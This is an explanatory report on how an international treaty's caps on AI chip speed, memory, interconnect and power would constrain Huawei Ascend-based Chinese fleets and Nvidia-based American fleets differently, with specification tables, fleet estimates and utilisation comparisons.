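# How Limits on Several Kinds of AI Hardware Would Constrain China and the United States Differently

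## The two fleets, and what it means to cap several things at once

AI systems run on specialised processors, so a treaty could slow or bound AI development by limiting those processors and the equipment around them. The most obvious limit is on calculating speed, but a treaty could also set a cap, or agreed upper limit, on memory, on the links that carry data between chips, or on electric power. If it capped all of these together, a country would have to stay under every cap at once. Such a set of limits is called a vector of caps.

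The same set of caps can stop China and the United States at different points. American companies fill their AI data centres mainly with Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies increasingly rely on Huawei's Ascend line, and an Ascend system needs more memory, networking and electricity to do the same amount of computation. Neither government appears to have published a position on such caps, so outsiders have to infer each side's likely demands from its hardware, interests and stated policy.

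A country's fleet, the unit of comparison here, is all the AI chips that its companies and state bodies own or run, along with the chips' memory, networks and power supply.

### What an AI chip does

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. A single multiplication or addition of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is a trillion operations per second, and a petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s) is a thousand times that.

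Speed depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. BF16 uses sixteen bits, FP8 eight and FP4 four. On Nvidia's B200, each halving of the bits doubles the speed, from 2,250 TFLOP/s at BF16 to 4,500 at FP8 and 9,000 at FP4. Makers also commonly quote "sparse" speeds, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros that fall in a set pattern. These are often double the ordinary "dense" speeds. Dense figures are safer to compare.

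From here on, "chip" has its everyday meaning of a package containing several pieces of silicon, called dies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, describes the parts in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, a report by Venkat Somala that it updated in September 2026. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them. Each stack is a pile of memory dies, connected to the logic by thousands of very short wires. A logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several in one package. Each package in Nvidia's Blackwell generation has two, with eight stacks of HBM. Counting logic dies instead of packages can therefore double the total. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages.

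Memory is measured by its capacity, in gigabytes (GB), and its bandwidth, the rate at which the logic can read it, in terabytes per second (TB/s). Both matter for running the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets, and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the company SiliconFlow. At eight bits each, the parameters fill 671 GB. Storing them takes nine of Nvidia's H100 chips or six of Huawei's Ascend 910C, and answering questions takes additional memory.

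To produce one token for a single user, the hardware has to read 37 GB of parameters. If a single 910C did all the reading, at 3.2 TB/s, this would take about 12 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, would take about a tenth of a millisecond, so the chip's logic would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users with each read, but the problem never goes away entirely. This is why Zuo and colleagues describe training as typically compute-intensive and decoding (producing an answer token by token) as often limited by memory bandwidth. Processing the user's prompt, called prefill, is closer to training in this respect.

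Interconnect is the third quantity. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. The chips that share a system's fastest links form a scale-up domain. Nvidia calls these links NVLink, and Huawei calls them UnifiedBus. A slower scale-out network connects these domains. Epoch AI reports, for example, that each chip in Nvidia's B300 racks can send 900 GB/s to other chips in its rack but only 100 GB/s to anything outside it. Here too the advertised numbers need care, because Nvidia and probably Huawei add both directions together. Blackwell's 900 GB/s each way therefore appears in brochures as 1.8 TB/s.

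Power is simple to define, but the figure depends on where it is measured. The B200 chip is rated for a maximum sustained draw of 1,000 watts. *NVIDIA B200*, a page from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the figure at 1,710 watts per chip, including each chip's share of overheads such as the host processor, network cards and cooling. For the whole building, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses a rule of thumb of roughly twice the chips' own rating.

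### The chips side by side

The figures for the H100, B200 and B300 come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, except that the H100's power comes from DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference* and the B300's from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. The figures for Rubin, the generation now entering mass production, come from Nvidia's product page as of late November 2026.

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech at the Huawei Connect conference, Xu (2025) announced two chips that use the same compute die: the 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT, for decoding and training. Huawei split them this way because HBM is scarce in China, so the 950PR uses cheaper, slower memory. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the memory and link figures for the older 910C and the memory figures for the 950PR.

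| Chip | BF16, TFLOP/s | FP8, TFLOP/s | FP4, TFLOP/s | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, TB/s | One-way link, TB/s | Chip power | Power with overheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 780 | none | none | 128 | 3.2 | 0.39 | – | about 1.4 kW |
| Ascend 950PR, announced | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Ascend 950PR, as sold | – | – | 1,560 | 112 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 600 W | – |
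| Ascend 950DT, announced | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Ascend 950DT, as sold | 425 | 804 | 1,560 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.39 to 0.84 | – | up to 1.8 kW |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 0.45 | 700 W | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 1,000 W | 1.71 kW |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 268 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 1,200 W | 1.9 kW |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 1.5 | – | about 2.5 kW |

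*All speeds are dense. A dash marks a figure missing from the sources named above and below. The last column mixes bases: server and cooling share for the B200 and B300, maximum input to an eight-chip server for the 950DT, a share of a whole system for the 910C, and a share of a 100-megawatt site for Rubin.*

The two 950 chips have two rows each because the products Huawei now lists fall short of what it announced. The 950PR reached the market on an accelerator card, the Atlas 350. TrendForce lists the card with 112 GB of memory and a 600-watt rating, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* gives its speed as 1.56 PFLOP/s at FP4. The best evidence for the 950DT is Huawei's page for the Atlas 650E, a server that holds eight of them. Dividing the server's totals by eight gives speeds about a fifth below those in the keynote, and two-thirds of the memory. The link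 speed depends on whether the server runs alone or paired with a second one. Huawei may well put a faster 950DT with more memory into its larger systems.

Nvidia's specifications have slipped too, though by less. One Nvidia page still lists Rubin at 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of two-way NVLink bandwidth, and marks those values as preliminary. The product page now lists 19.2 TB/s and 3.0 TB/s. SemiAnalysis had expected early units to have closer to 20 TB/s of memory bandwidth, because memory makers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia wanted.

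The 910C's figure of 780 TFLOP/s comes from dividing a 384-chip system's 300 PFLOP/s by 384. A second calculation gives nearly the same result. Zuo and colleagues report that each chip processes 6,688 tokens per second in prefill, or 4.45 tokens per second for each TFLOP/s, which implies about 1,500 trillion operations per second. That is the speed for INT8, an eight-bit whole-number format that the 910C uses in place of FP8. Sixteen-bit speed is usually half of eight-bit speed, which gives about 750 TFLOP/s.

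The newer 950DT, as sold, is slower than the 910C by nearly half at sixteen bits. Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is manufacturing yield, since Taiwan's TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on China's SMIC, whose less mature process makes large dies especially costly. The 950 does add native support for FP8 and FP4. How a fleet of 950s compared with a fleet of 910Cs under a cap on speed would therefore depend heavily on the precision at which the treaty measured speed.

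### Two complete systems

Comparing single chips understates Huawei's capability, because its engineers make up for weak chips by joining many of them. Its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, the hardware that runs its CloudMatrix 384 cloud service, links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, 12 for computing and 4 for network switches. Xu said that by September 2025 the company had deployed more than 300 of these machines to over 20 customers, or about 115,000 chips if every machine was full size. The nearest American counterpart is the GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

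*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a SemiAnalysis comparison of the two systems, puts Huawei's at 300 PFLOP/s of dense BF16 and 4.1 times the American rack's power. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives the American rack's power as 1.87 kilowatts per chip with overheads, or about 135 kilowatts in all, which would put the CloudMatrix at around 550 kilowatts. The other figures in the American column come from Nvidia's specification table, with the sparse and two-way figures halved.

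| Quantity | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Host processors | 192 | 36 | 5.3 |
| Dense BF16 speed | 300 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity | 49 TB | 13.4 TB | 3.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| One-way link speed, all chips | about 150 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 2.3 |
| Power | about 550 kW | about 135 kW | 4.1 |

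Huawei's CloudMatrix beats the NVL72 on speed, memory and links, but draws more power. Under a treaty, a country would have a limited amount of each quantity in the table, so the useful comparison is how much of each a system uses per unit of speed. Dividing the other ratios by the speed ratio of 1.7 gives this. For each PFLOP/s at BF16, the CloudMatrix has 2.2 times as much memory as the NVL72, about 1.3 times the memory bandwidth and 1.4 times the link speed, and it draws 2.5 times the power.

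These multiples apply to one pair of machines doing 16-bit arithmetic. The NVL72 can also calculate at FP4, where it reaches 720 PFLOP/s. The 910C supports nothing below eight bits, and at INT8 the whole CloudMatrix reaches the equivalent of about 580 PFLOP/s. Comparing each machine at its fastest setting roughly doubles the multiples.

### How far apart the fleets are in size

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's dense FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s. The 910C lacks FP8, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 TFLOP/s. On this scale, a 910C equals about 0.8 H100s, a 950 about 0.5, and a Rubin nearly nine.

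Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Most of the gap comes from performance per chip. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip is worth 3.9 H100s, while the average Ascend is worth 0.6.

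The Chinese total can be reproduced from Epoch AI's mix for the year, which is 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT. With the weights above, the 910Cs contribute about 340,000 H100-equivalents and the two 950s about 540,000. The estimate therefore depends on the speeds Huawei announced. If all the 950s ran at the FP8 speed that Huawei lists for its eight-chip server, the total would fall to about 770,000, and the ratio between the two companies would go from 26 to 1 to about 30 to 1. That is a modest correction given how uncertain the chip counts are.

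A larger uncertainty is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. It depends heavily on software, and Huawei's is younger than Nvidia's. Epoch AI recounts that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. H100-equivalents don't account for utilisation or memory. Huawei does relatively better on memory, because its Ascend chips have more memory bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic than Nvidia's current mix of chips.

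### Neither fleet is pure

Nvidia's annual output can't be used as a measure of either country's fleet, because Nvidia sells all over the world (a single project in Japan is to take 27,500 Rubin chips) and both countries use chips from several makers.

For China, the best count by maker covers 2025 shipments. The Decoder reports about 4 million AI accelerator cards, citing figures from the market research firm IDC that Reuters had seen.

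| Maker | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 2,200,000 | 55% |
| Huawei | about 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% |
| Other Chinese makers | about 340,000 | 8% |
| AMD | – | 4% |

By this count, the fleet China was building in 2025 had more Nvidia cards than Huawei cards, but Huawei may have supplied more of its computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) found that over the previous year Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least in rated FLOP/s. Both findings can be true because the Nvidia chips that American rules allowed into China were mostly reduced versions, and a card count ignores differences in performance. Nvidia could regain the lead, since in April 2026 it was preparing to export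 the H200, which has the H100's full arithmetic speed and so more computing power than any current Ascend.

Such totals also leave out two parts of the Chinese fleet: smuggled hardware and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled in 2024 alone, and press reports suggest at least tens of thousands more chips in 2025. No count of the rented capacity is available. If a Chinese company rents chips that an American company owns in a third country, the chips belong to the American fleet by ownership and to the Chinese fleet by use. Treaty negotiators would have to choose which fleet to count them in, or count them twice.

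The American fleet is less mixed by country of origin, but it includes many chips that aren't Nvidia's. Google held the equivalent of around 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's tracked total, and its own TPU chips made up almost 4 million of that. Amazon also has its own chips, called Trainium, all of which Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) assigns to Amazon. Nvidia still supplied most of the computing power of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

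The same figures give a rough size for the two fleets. If Google's 5 million was a quarter of the world total, that total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest American owners held 71% of it (about 14 million), up from 63% at the start of 2024. TPUs alone were therefore more than a quarter of what the five held. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about a million, less than any one of the top American companies. The ratio between the five and all of China was thus 14 to 1, narrower than the 26 to 1 in current output, partly because the ownership figures include China's Nvidia purchases. These totals will go out of date quickly, since Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 alone is larger than the world's tracked total at the end of 2025.

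Comparing Ascend with Nvidia is still the natural starting point, since these are the chips each country can most easily make or buy in quantity. But the effect of any cap depends on the mix of chips in each country's fleet. An H200 in a Chinese data centre uses the same amount of memory and power relative to its computing performance as an H200 in an American one.

### Finding the ceiling that stops a fleet

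Suppose each chip uses a fixed amount of every capped quantity: so many TFLOP/s, so many gigabytes, so many watts. For each ceiling, divide the ceiling by the amount that one chip uses. The answer is the number of chips that this ceiling would allow if it were the only one. The fleet has to respect them all, so the largest permitted fleet is the smallest of these answers:

**largest fleet = the smallest of (ceiling ÷ amount used per chip), taken over all the ceilings**

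The ceiling that allows the smallest fleet binds, meaning that it stops the fleet from growing. Any other ceiling is slack, because the fleet stops growing before reaching it.

In an invented example, Country A's chip has a speed of 1 unit and 100 GB of memory, and Country B's has a speed of 4 units and 200 GB. Both countries sign the same treaty, which sets ceilings of 4 million units of speed and 300 million GB of memory.

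| | Chips that the speed ceiling allows | Chips that the memory ceiling allows | Largest fleet | Total speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 million | 3 million | 3 million | 3 million units |
| Country B | 1 million | 1.5 million | 1 million | 4 million units |

The treaty gave both countries the same memory and speed limits, but Country B ends up with a third more computing power than Country A. Country A reaches its memory limit with a quarter of its speed allowance unused, while Country B uses its full speed allowance and has a third of its memory allowance left over.

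If the memory ceiling rises by 10 million GB, Country A can add 100,000 chips and 100,000 units of speed. Country B gains nothing, because memory was not limiting it. Economists call the gain from raising a ceiling by one unit the ceiling's shadow price. The shadow price of memory is 0.01 units of speed per gigabyte for Country A and zero for Country B. Country A's shadow price falls to zero too once the memory ceiling reaches 400 million GB, because Country A then reaches the speed ceiling.

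Real fleets mix different chips, so the amount per chip has to be an average over the mix. A fleet may also never reach the treaty's limits. If China can make or buy only a million chips, that supply limits its fleet, and any ceiling that would allow more than a million has no effect.

The amounts per chip can also change quickly. Huawei announced the 950DT with 144 GB of memory but now offers it with 96 GB. Early reports said Nvidia's next flagship, Rubin Ultra, would have a terabyte, but Epoch AI now describes configurations as low as 192 GB under discussion, because memory has become scarce and expensive for everyone. A treaty that made memory scarce by law would also push designers to use less of it per chip, so dividing the cap by today's memory per chip estimates the fleet at signing better than the fleet five years later.

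Lastly, the rule works only for quantities that add up across a fleet, such as gigabytes and watts. A limit on how many chips may share one scale-up domain applies to each machine, so a country could still build as many smaller machines as it liked. The limit would instead lower utilisation, and dividing a ceiling by an amount per chip cannot measure that loss.

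## A ceiling on computing speed

To check a ceiling on computing speed, inspectors would count a country's AI chips by type, multiply each count by that type's rated speed, and add up the results. Rated speed, or peak speed, is the speed a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units worked on every clock cycle. Anyone who knows the chip's design and clock rate can calculate it without running a program.

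A shared ceiling of this kind would constrain the United States long before China. The five largest American owners have 14 million H100-equivalents, so under a ceiling of 5 million they would have to switch off nearly two-thirds of their computing power. China has one million and could grow fivefold. At Huawei's estimated 2026 output, China would need four and a half years to reach the ceiling with Huawei's chips alone.

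Imports could help China reach the ceiling sooner. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire considers a scenario in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in one year. Those chips would cover three-quarters of the distance to the ceiling. China's shadow price for speed would be zero until it reached the ceiling.

### The limits in published proposals

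Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, and two of these set a strict limit on speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit anything above 10^19 FLOP/s and require a licence above 10^17. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* puts both lines ten times higher, at 10^20 and 10^18. A third proposal, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, has no strict speed limit but would monitor groups of chips above the level of 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s at sixteen bits. (It also has a memory test, which belongs to the next section.)

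Aguirre's limit applies to each AI system separately, so a country could run many clusters just below it. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* describes it as a limit on the rate of computation behind a model's outputs. For a model that runs steadily, the *Appendixes* approximate this rate by the total speed of the cluster running it. A ceiling on a country's whole fleet of chips would have to be much higher, since 14 million H100-equivalents run at about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s at sixteen bits, and China's one million at about 10^21.

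Still, 10^20 FLOP/s, or 100,000 PFLOP/s, is a useful ceiling for a worked example. The table shows how much hardware fits under it, first at BF16 and then at each machine's fastest number format, which is INT8 for Huawei and FP4 for Nvidia.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one system at BF16 | 300 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s |
| Systems under the limit | 333 | 556 |
| AI chips under the limit | 128,000 | 40,000 |
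| Speed of one system at its fastest setting | about 580 PFLOP/s | 720 PFLOP/s |
| Systems under the limit | about 172 | 139 |
| AI chips under the limit | about 66,000 | 10,000 |

Huawei had deployed more than 300 machines of this type by September 2025. Joined together, they would have made roughly one cluster at the BF16 limit. The table also shows that the Huawei cluster has more than three times as many chips as an Nvidia cluster of equal speed at BF16, and more than six times as many at the fastest settings, each with its own memory and links.

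A speed limit also sets a minimum time for a large training run. Aguirre would cap the total computation behind any model at 10^27 FLOP. A cluster at his speed limit, achieving 30% of its peak, would need a little over a year to reach that cap. A cluster at Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP per second would need more than ten years at the same efficiency.

The lower thresholds are much harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, from a single open-source study, that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. That is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, which together perform almost exactly 10^19 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. A 10^17 FLOP/s cluster has about 100 H100s and fits in a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling equipment outside. An Ascend cluster of the same speed would be somewhat easier to find because it draws more power.

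### How the choice of precision moves the gap

Aguirre does not specify a numerical precision for his thresholds. He asks a standards body, such as NIST in the United States and then ISO or IEEE internationally, to write a detailed rule for counting FLOP/s. The precision chosen would greatly affect how many chips reach a threshold. Reaching his reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s takes 250 of Nvidia's Rubin chips (about three and a half racks) at BF16, but only 29 (less than half a rack) at FP4.

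The rule would also change the measured gap between the two countries' chips. This table uses the speeds Huawei announced for the Ascend 950.

| Precision | Ascend 950, PFLOP/s | B300, PFLOP/s | Rubin, PFLOP/s | B300 ÷ 950 | Rubin ÷ 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | about 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 8 |
| FP8 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| FP4 | 2.0 | 13.5 | 35.0 | 6.75 | 17.5 |

*The BF16 figure for the 950 assumes half the FP8 speed.*

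By the lower speeds that Huawei lists for its eight-chip server, the B300 is 5.3 times as fast as Huawei's chip at BF16, 5.6 times at FP8 and 8.7 times at FP4. The choice of precision matters more with each Nvidia generation. The B300 has the same BF16 and FP8 speeds as the B200 but is 50% faster at FP4, and Rubin is nearly nine times as fast at FP4 as at BF16. A ceiling measured at BF16 would leave most of that growth outside the treaty.

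Huawei's 910C raises a different problem because it has no native FP8 or FP4. If a treaty counted only native FP8 operations, the 910C's speed would be recorded as zero, and the 430,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would not use up any of China's allowance. Inspectors could instead count its sixteen-bit speed, because software can run eight-bit numbers through the wider format. A 910C would then be worth about 0.4 of an H100 at FP8. If they accepted INT8 as equivalent to FP8, it would be worth about 0.8, which is close to Epoch AI's conversion. A B300 is three times as fast as a 910C under the INT8 rule and almost six times as fast under the sixteen-bit rule.

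American export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in each number format by the number of bits per operation and takes the highest result, so a chip doesn't score zero for lacking a format. With speed in TFLOP/s, the 910C scores about 12,500, the Ascend 950 8,000, the H100 15,800 and the B300 54,000. McGuire puts the TPP of the best American chips at about five times that of Huawei's best and projects that the ratio will reach seventeen by late 2027. McGuire also notes that the 950 scores below the older 910C.

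TPP counts one sixteen-bit operation as equal to four four-bit operations, and it isn't obvious that this ratio is right. *Back to Bits* (2025) illustrates the problem with two computers that report the same FLOP/s, one at 64 bits and the other at 8, and proposes measuring how much information passes through the computation instead. For AI, the practical question is whether four-bit arithmetic is good enough for the work. It is already useful for running models. For training, *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports the somewhat encouraging result that models trained with at least 75% of the computation in simulated FP4 had error within about 1% of a full-precision run. But the experiments ran no faster, because no Ascend chip could yet run the FP4 formats natively and the team had to simulate them in BF16. If FP4 training works at large scale, FP4 speeds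 will be a fair measure of training power. Until then, they overstate what both fleets can do in training, especially Nvidia's.

Inspectors would also need their own way of calculating peak speed at any precision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined Huawei's claim that its 910B was 80 TFLOP/s faster than the original 910. About a quarter of the increase seems to come from a change in how Huawei calculates peak performance. Inspectors couldn't rely on the name on the package either. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT with different numbers of working cores, because Huawei sells partly defective chips as lower grades. A treaty would have to list a speed for each grade.

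### Rated speed and achieved speed

No real workload runs at peak speed. The usual measure of how close a training run comes is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as follows:

**MFU = (tokens processed per second × FLOP needed per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s**

Training takes roughly six FLOP per token for each parameter the model uses, plus an amount for the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others. The forward pass through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. The guide recommends more than 40% utilization in training. Large runs often miss that because chips wait for data from other chips or sit idle while earlier stages of the model finish.

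The most detailed figures for Ascend come from Huawei's own Pangu team. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The first setup used 4,000 Ascend chips and reached 18.9% utilisation. After the team reorganised the communication between chips, overlapped it with computation, and spread the work more evenly, utilisation reached 30.0% on 6,000 chips. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that the same methods raised utilisation for a smaller model by 35% in relative terms.

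Results on Nvidia chips vary just as widely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on B300s and 18% on average. *Neurograf v1* (2026), about a family of Romanian language models, reports 48–52% for its mid-sized models, though on only four H100s and with models of at most 3.2 billion parameters.

| Training run | Hardware | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, before tuning | 4,000 Ascends | 18.9% |
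| Pangu Ultra MoE, after tuning | 6,000 Ascends | 30.0% |
| Beam | Nvidia B300s | 21% steady, 18% average |
| Neurograf, mid-sized models | 4 Nvidia H100s | 48–52% |

These numbers don't establish that Ascend fleets waste more of their speed than Nvidia fleets. Huawei's tuned run used a larger share of peak speed than Beam's, but Huawei had an incentive to publish a run that went well, and a B300 is harder to keep busy because it is so much faster. At 21% of its BF16 peak, a B300 delivers about 470 TFLOP/s. A 910C at 30% would deliver about 230 TFLOP/s, or half as much, although its peak is only a third of the B300's.

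The accounting differs from run to run too. Beam's 21% is a share of the BF16 peak, and would be about 10% of the FP8 peak. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on AI-written training software, counts the FLOP of each part of the model separately. For a one-billion-parameter model on Ascend, an optional extra prediction layer makes up 18.3% of the count, so excluding it from the count would lower the reported utilisation by almost a fifth.

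McGuire cites a direct comparison by DeepSeek researchers, who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The 910C's sixteen-bit peak is 79% of the H100's, so this would mean that it achieves about three-quarters of the H100's utilisation. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* instead treats the 60% as the ratio of the two chips' BF16 peaks, which would mean there is no utilisation gap, and notes that details of the test are unavailable.

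### The software gap

The difficulties developers have had are better evidence of a gap. Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA programming platform is CANN, which includes a library of basic operations, a compiler and the software through which chips exchange results. Most AI code assumes CUDA, so developers have to adapt it for Huawei's Ascend chips. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image model trained and run entirely on Ascend. The model's mixture-of-experts code had to be rebuilt because the original used a component written for Nvidia-style chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend systems, found that Huawei's version of a popular program for serving models only partly matched the CUDA version, and that how closely it matched depended on the release.

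DeepSeek has tested Huawei's Ascend chips harder than any other outside company that has spoken publicly about them. After the failed R2 run, it went back to Nvidia. According to the Shenzhen government's account in James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, a Huawei-led team used 1,000 910Cs in June 2026 to post-train a DeepSeek model, adjusting all 1.6 trillion of its parameters. Post-training refines a finished model and normally takes far less computation than the original training. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote at the time that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at running finished models (inference) but struggling with training.

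Since then the software has improved quickly. On September 30 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its low-level programs. On December 1 it released the system it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) explains that other teams can now reuse work that each previously had to do alone. The larger test would come in 2027, when DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950s (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the report to a Chinese newspaper that cited several industry sources.

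Experts disagree about how far Huawei's software is behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI puts CANN years behind CUDA, while Shan and Patel, writing a month later, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". They may disagree partly because they looked at different workloads. Shan and Patel rely on chip tests and DeepSeek's code for running models, where Ascend is strongest, while Epoch AI's main example is a failed training run. A large gap still seems likely for frontier training, and V5 should show whether it has closed.

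### Whether to cap peak speed or achieved speed

A ceiling on peak speed does not account for how much of that speed each country's software can use. Suppose China and the United States are each allowed 10^20 FLOP/s, and China achieves 30% of it while the United States achieves 40%. China would get a quarter less computation from the same allowance.

A ceiling on achieved speed would remove this penalty but would be much harder to verify. Inspectors would have to know how many tokens each cluster processes and how many operations each token takes. The second number depends on the model's size and design, which companies guard closely. Inspectors would also have to measure continuously, since an operator could run slow code during an inspection and fast code afterwards. Epoch AI notes that the choice of serving software alone can change the performance of identical hardware more than tenfold.

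Achieved speed also changes as software improves. When the Pangu team raised its utilization from 18.9% to 30.0%, each chip did 59% more useful work, though its rated speed stayed the same. If the team had already been at an achieved-speed ceiling, it would have had to switch off more than a third of its chips to comply. Giving China a larger peak allowance to offset its weaker software would also be flawed, because China would keep the extra allowance after its software caught up.

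Published proposals mostly rely on counting hardware. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations, from which peak speed can be calculated directly. Five would also have operators report how much computing they use. Only two include hardware limits on a chip's speed or the precisions it can use. Aguirre would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and work up to cryptographic proof of the computation behind each output. For now, a ceiling on peak speed is the only version inspectors could check without trusting the operator, although it is unfair to the side with weaker software.

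### How designers would adapt

Once peak speed is scarce, wasting less of it becomes more valuable. The easiest way to do this is to give the same arithmetic units more memory and faster links. In a cluster with exactly 10^20 FLOP/s at FP8, total memory bandwidth depends on which chip is used.

| Chip | Chips in the cluster | Total bandwidth, PB/s | Operations per byte needed to keep the chip busy |
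|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, announced | 100,000 | 400 | 250 |
| Nvidia H100 | 50,500 | 169 | 591 |
| Nvidia B300 | 22,200 | 178 | 563 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 5,700 | 110 | 911 |

*PB/s: petabytes, or thousands of terabytes, per second. Rubin's row uses the 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth on Nvidia's current product page. At the preliminary 22 TB/s, which Epoch AI uses, the row would read about 126 PB/s and 795 operations per byte.*

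The last column is the chip's speed divided by its bandwidth. Work that does fewer operations per byte than this leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time. A job that does 200 operations per byte could use at most 80% of the 950DT's speed, but only 36% of the B300's and 22% of Rubin's (25% at the preliminary bandwidth). Bandwidth is often the limit when a model is producing answers. In that case, the Ascend cluster could do more than twice as much work as a B300 cluster with the same rated speed, if its software were as good. That advantage could outweigh the software penalty, but it would help little in training, which does far more arithmetic per byte.

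Nvidia could move in the same direction by pairing each logic die with more memory, or by selling chips with some arithmetic units turned off. Operators can also use different sets of chips for the compute-heavy and memory-heavy phases of answering a question, which raises utilisation while total peak speed stays the same. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform. Huawei's split between the 950PR and 950DT serves the same purpose.

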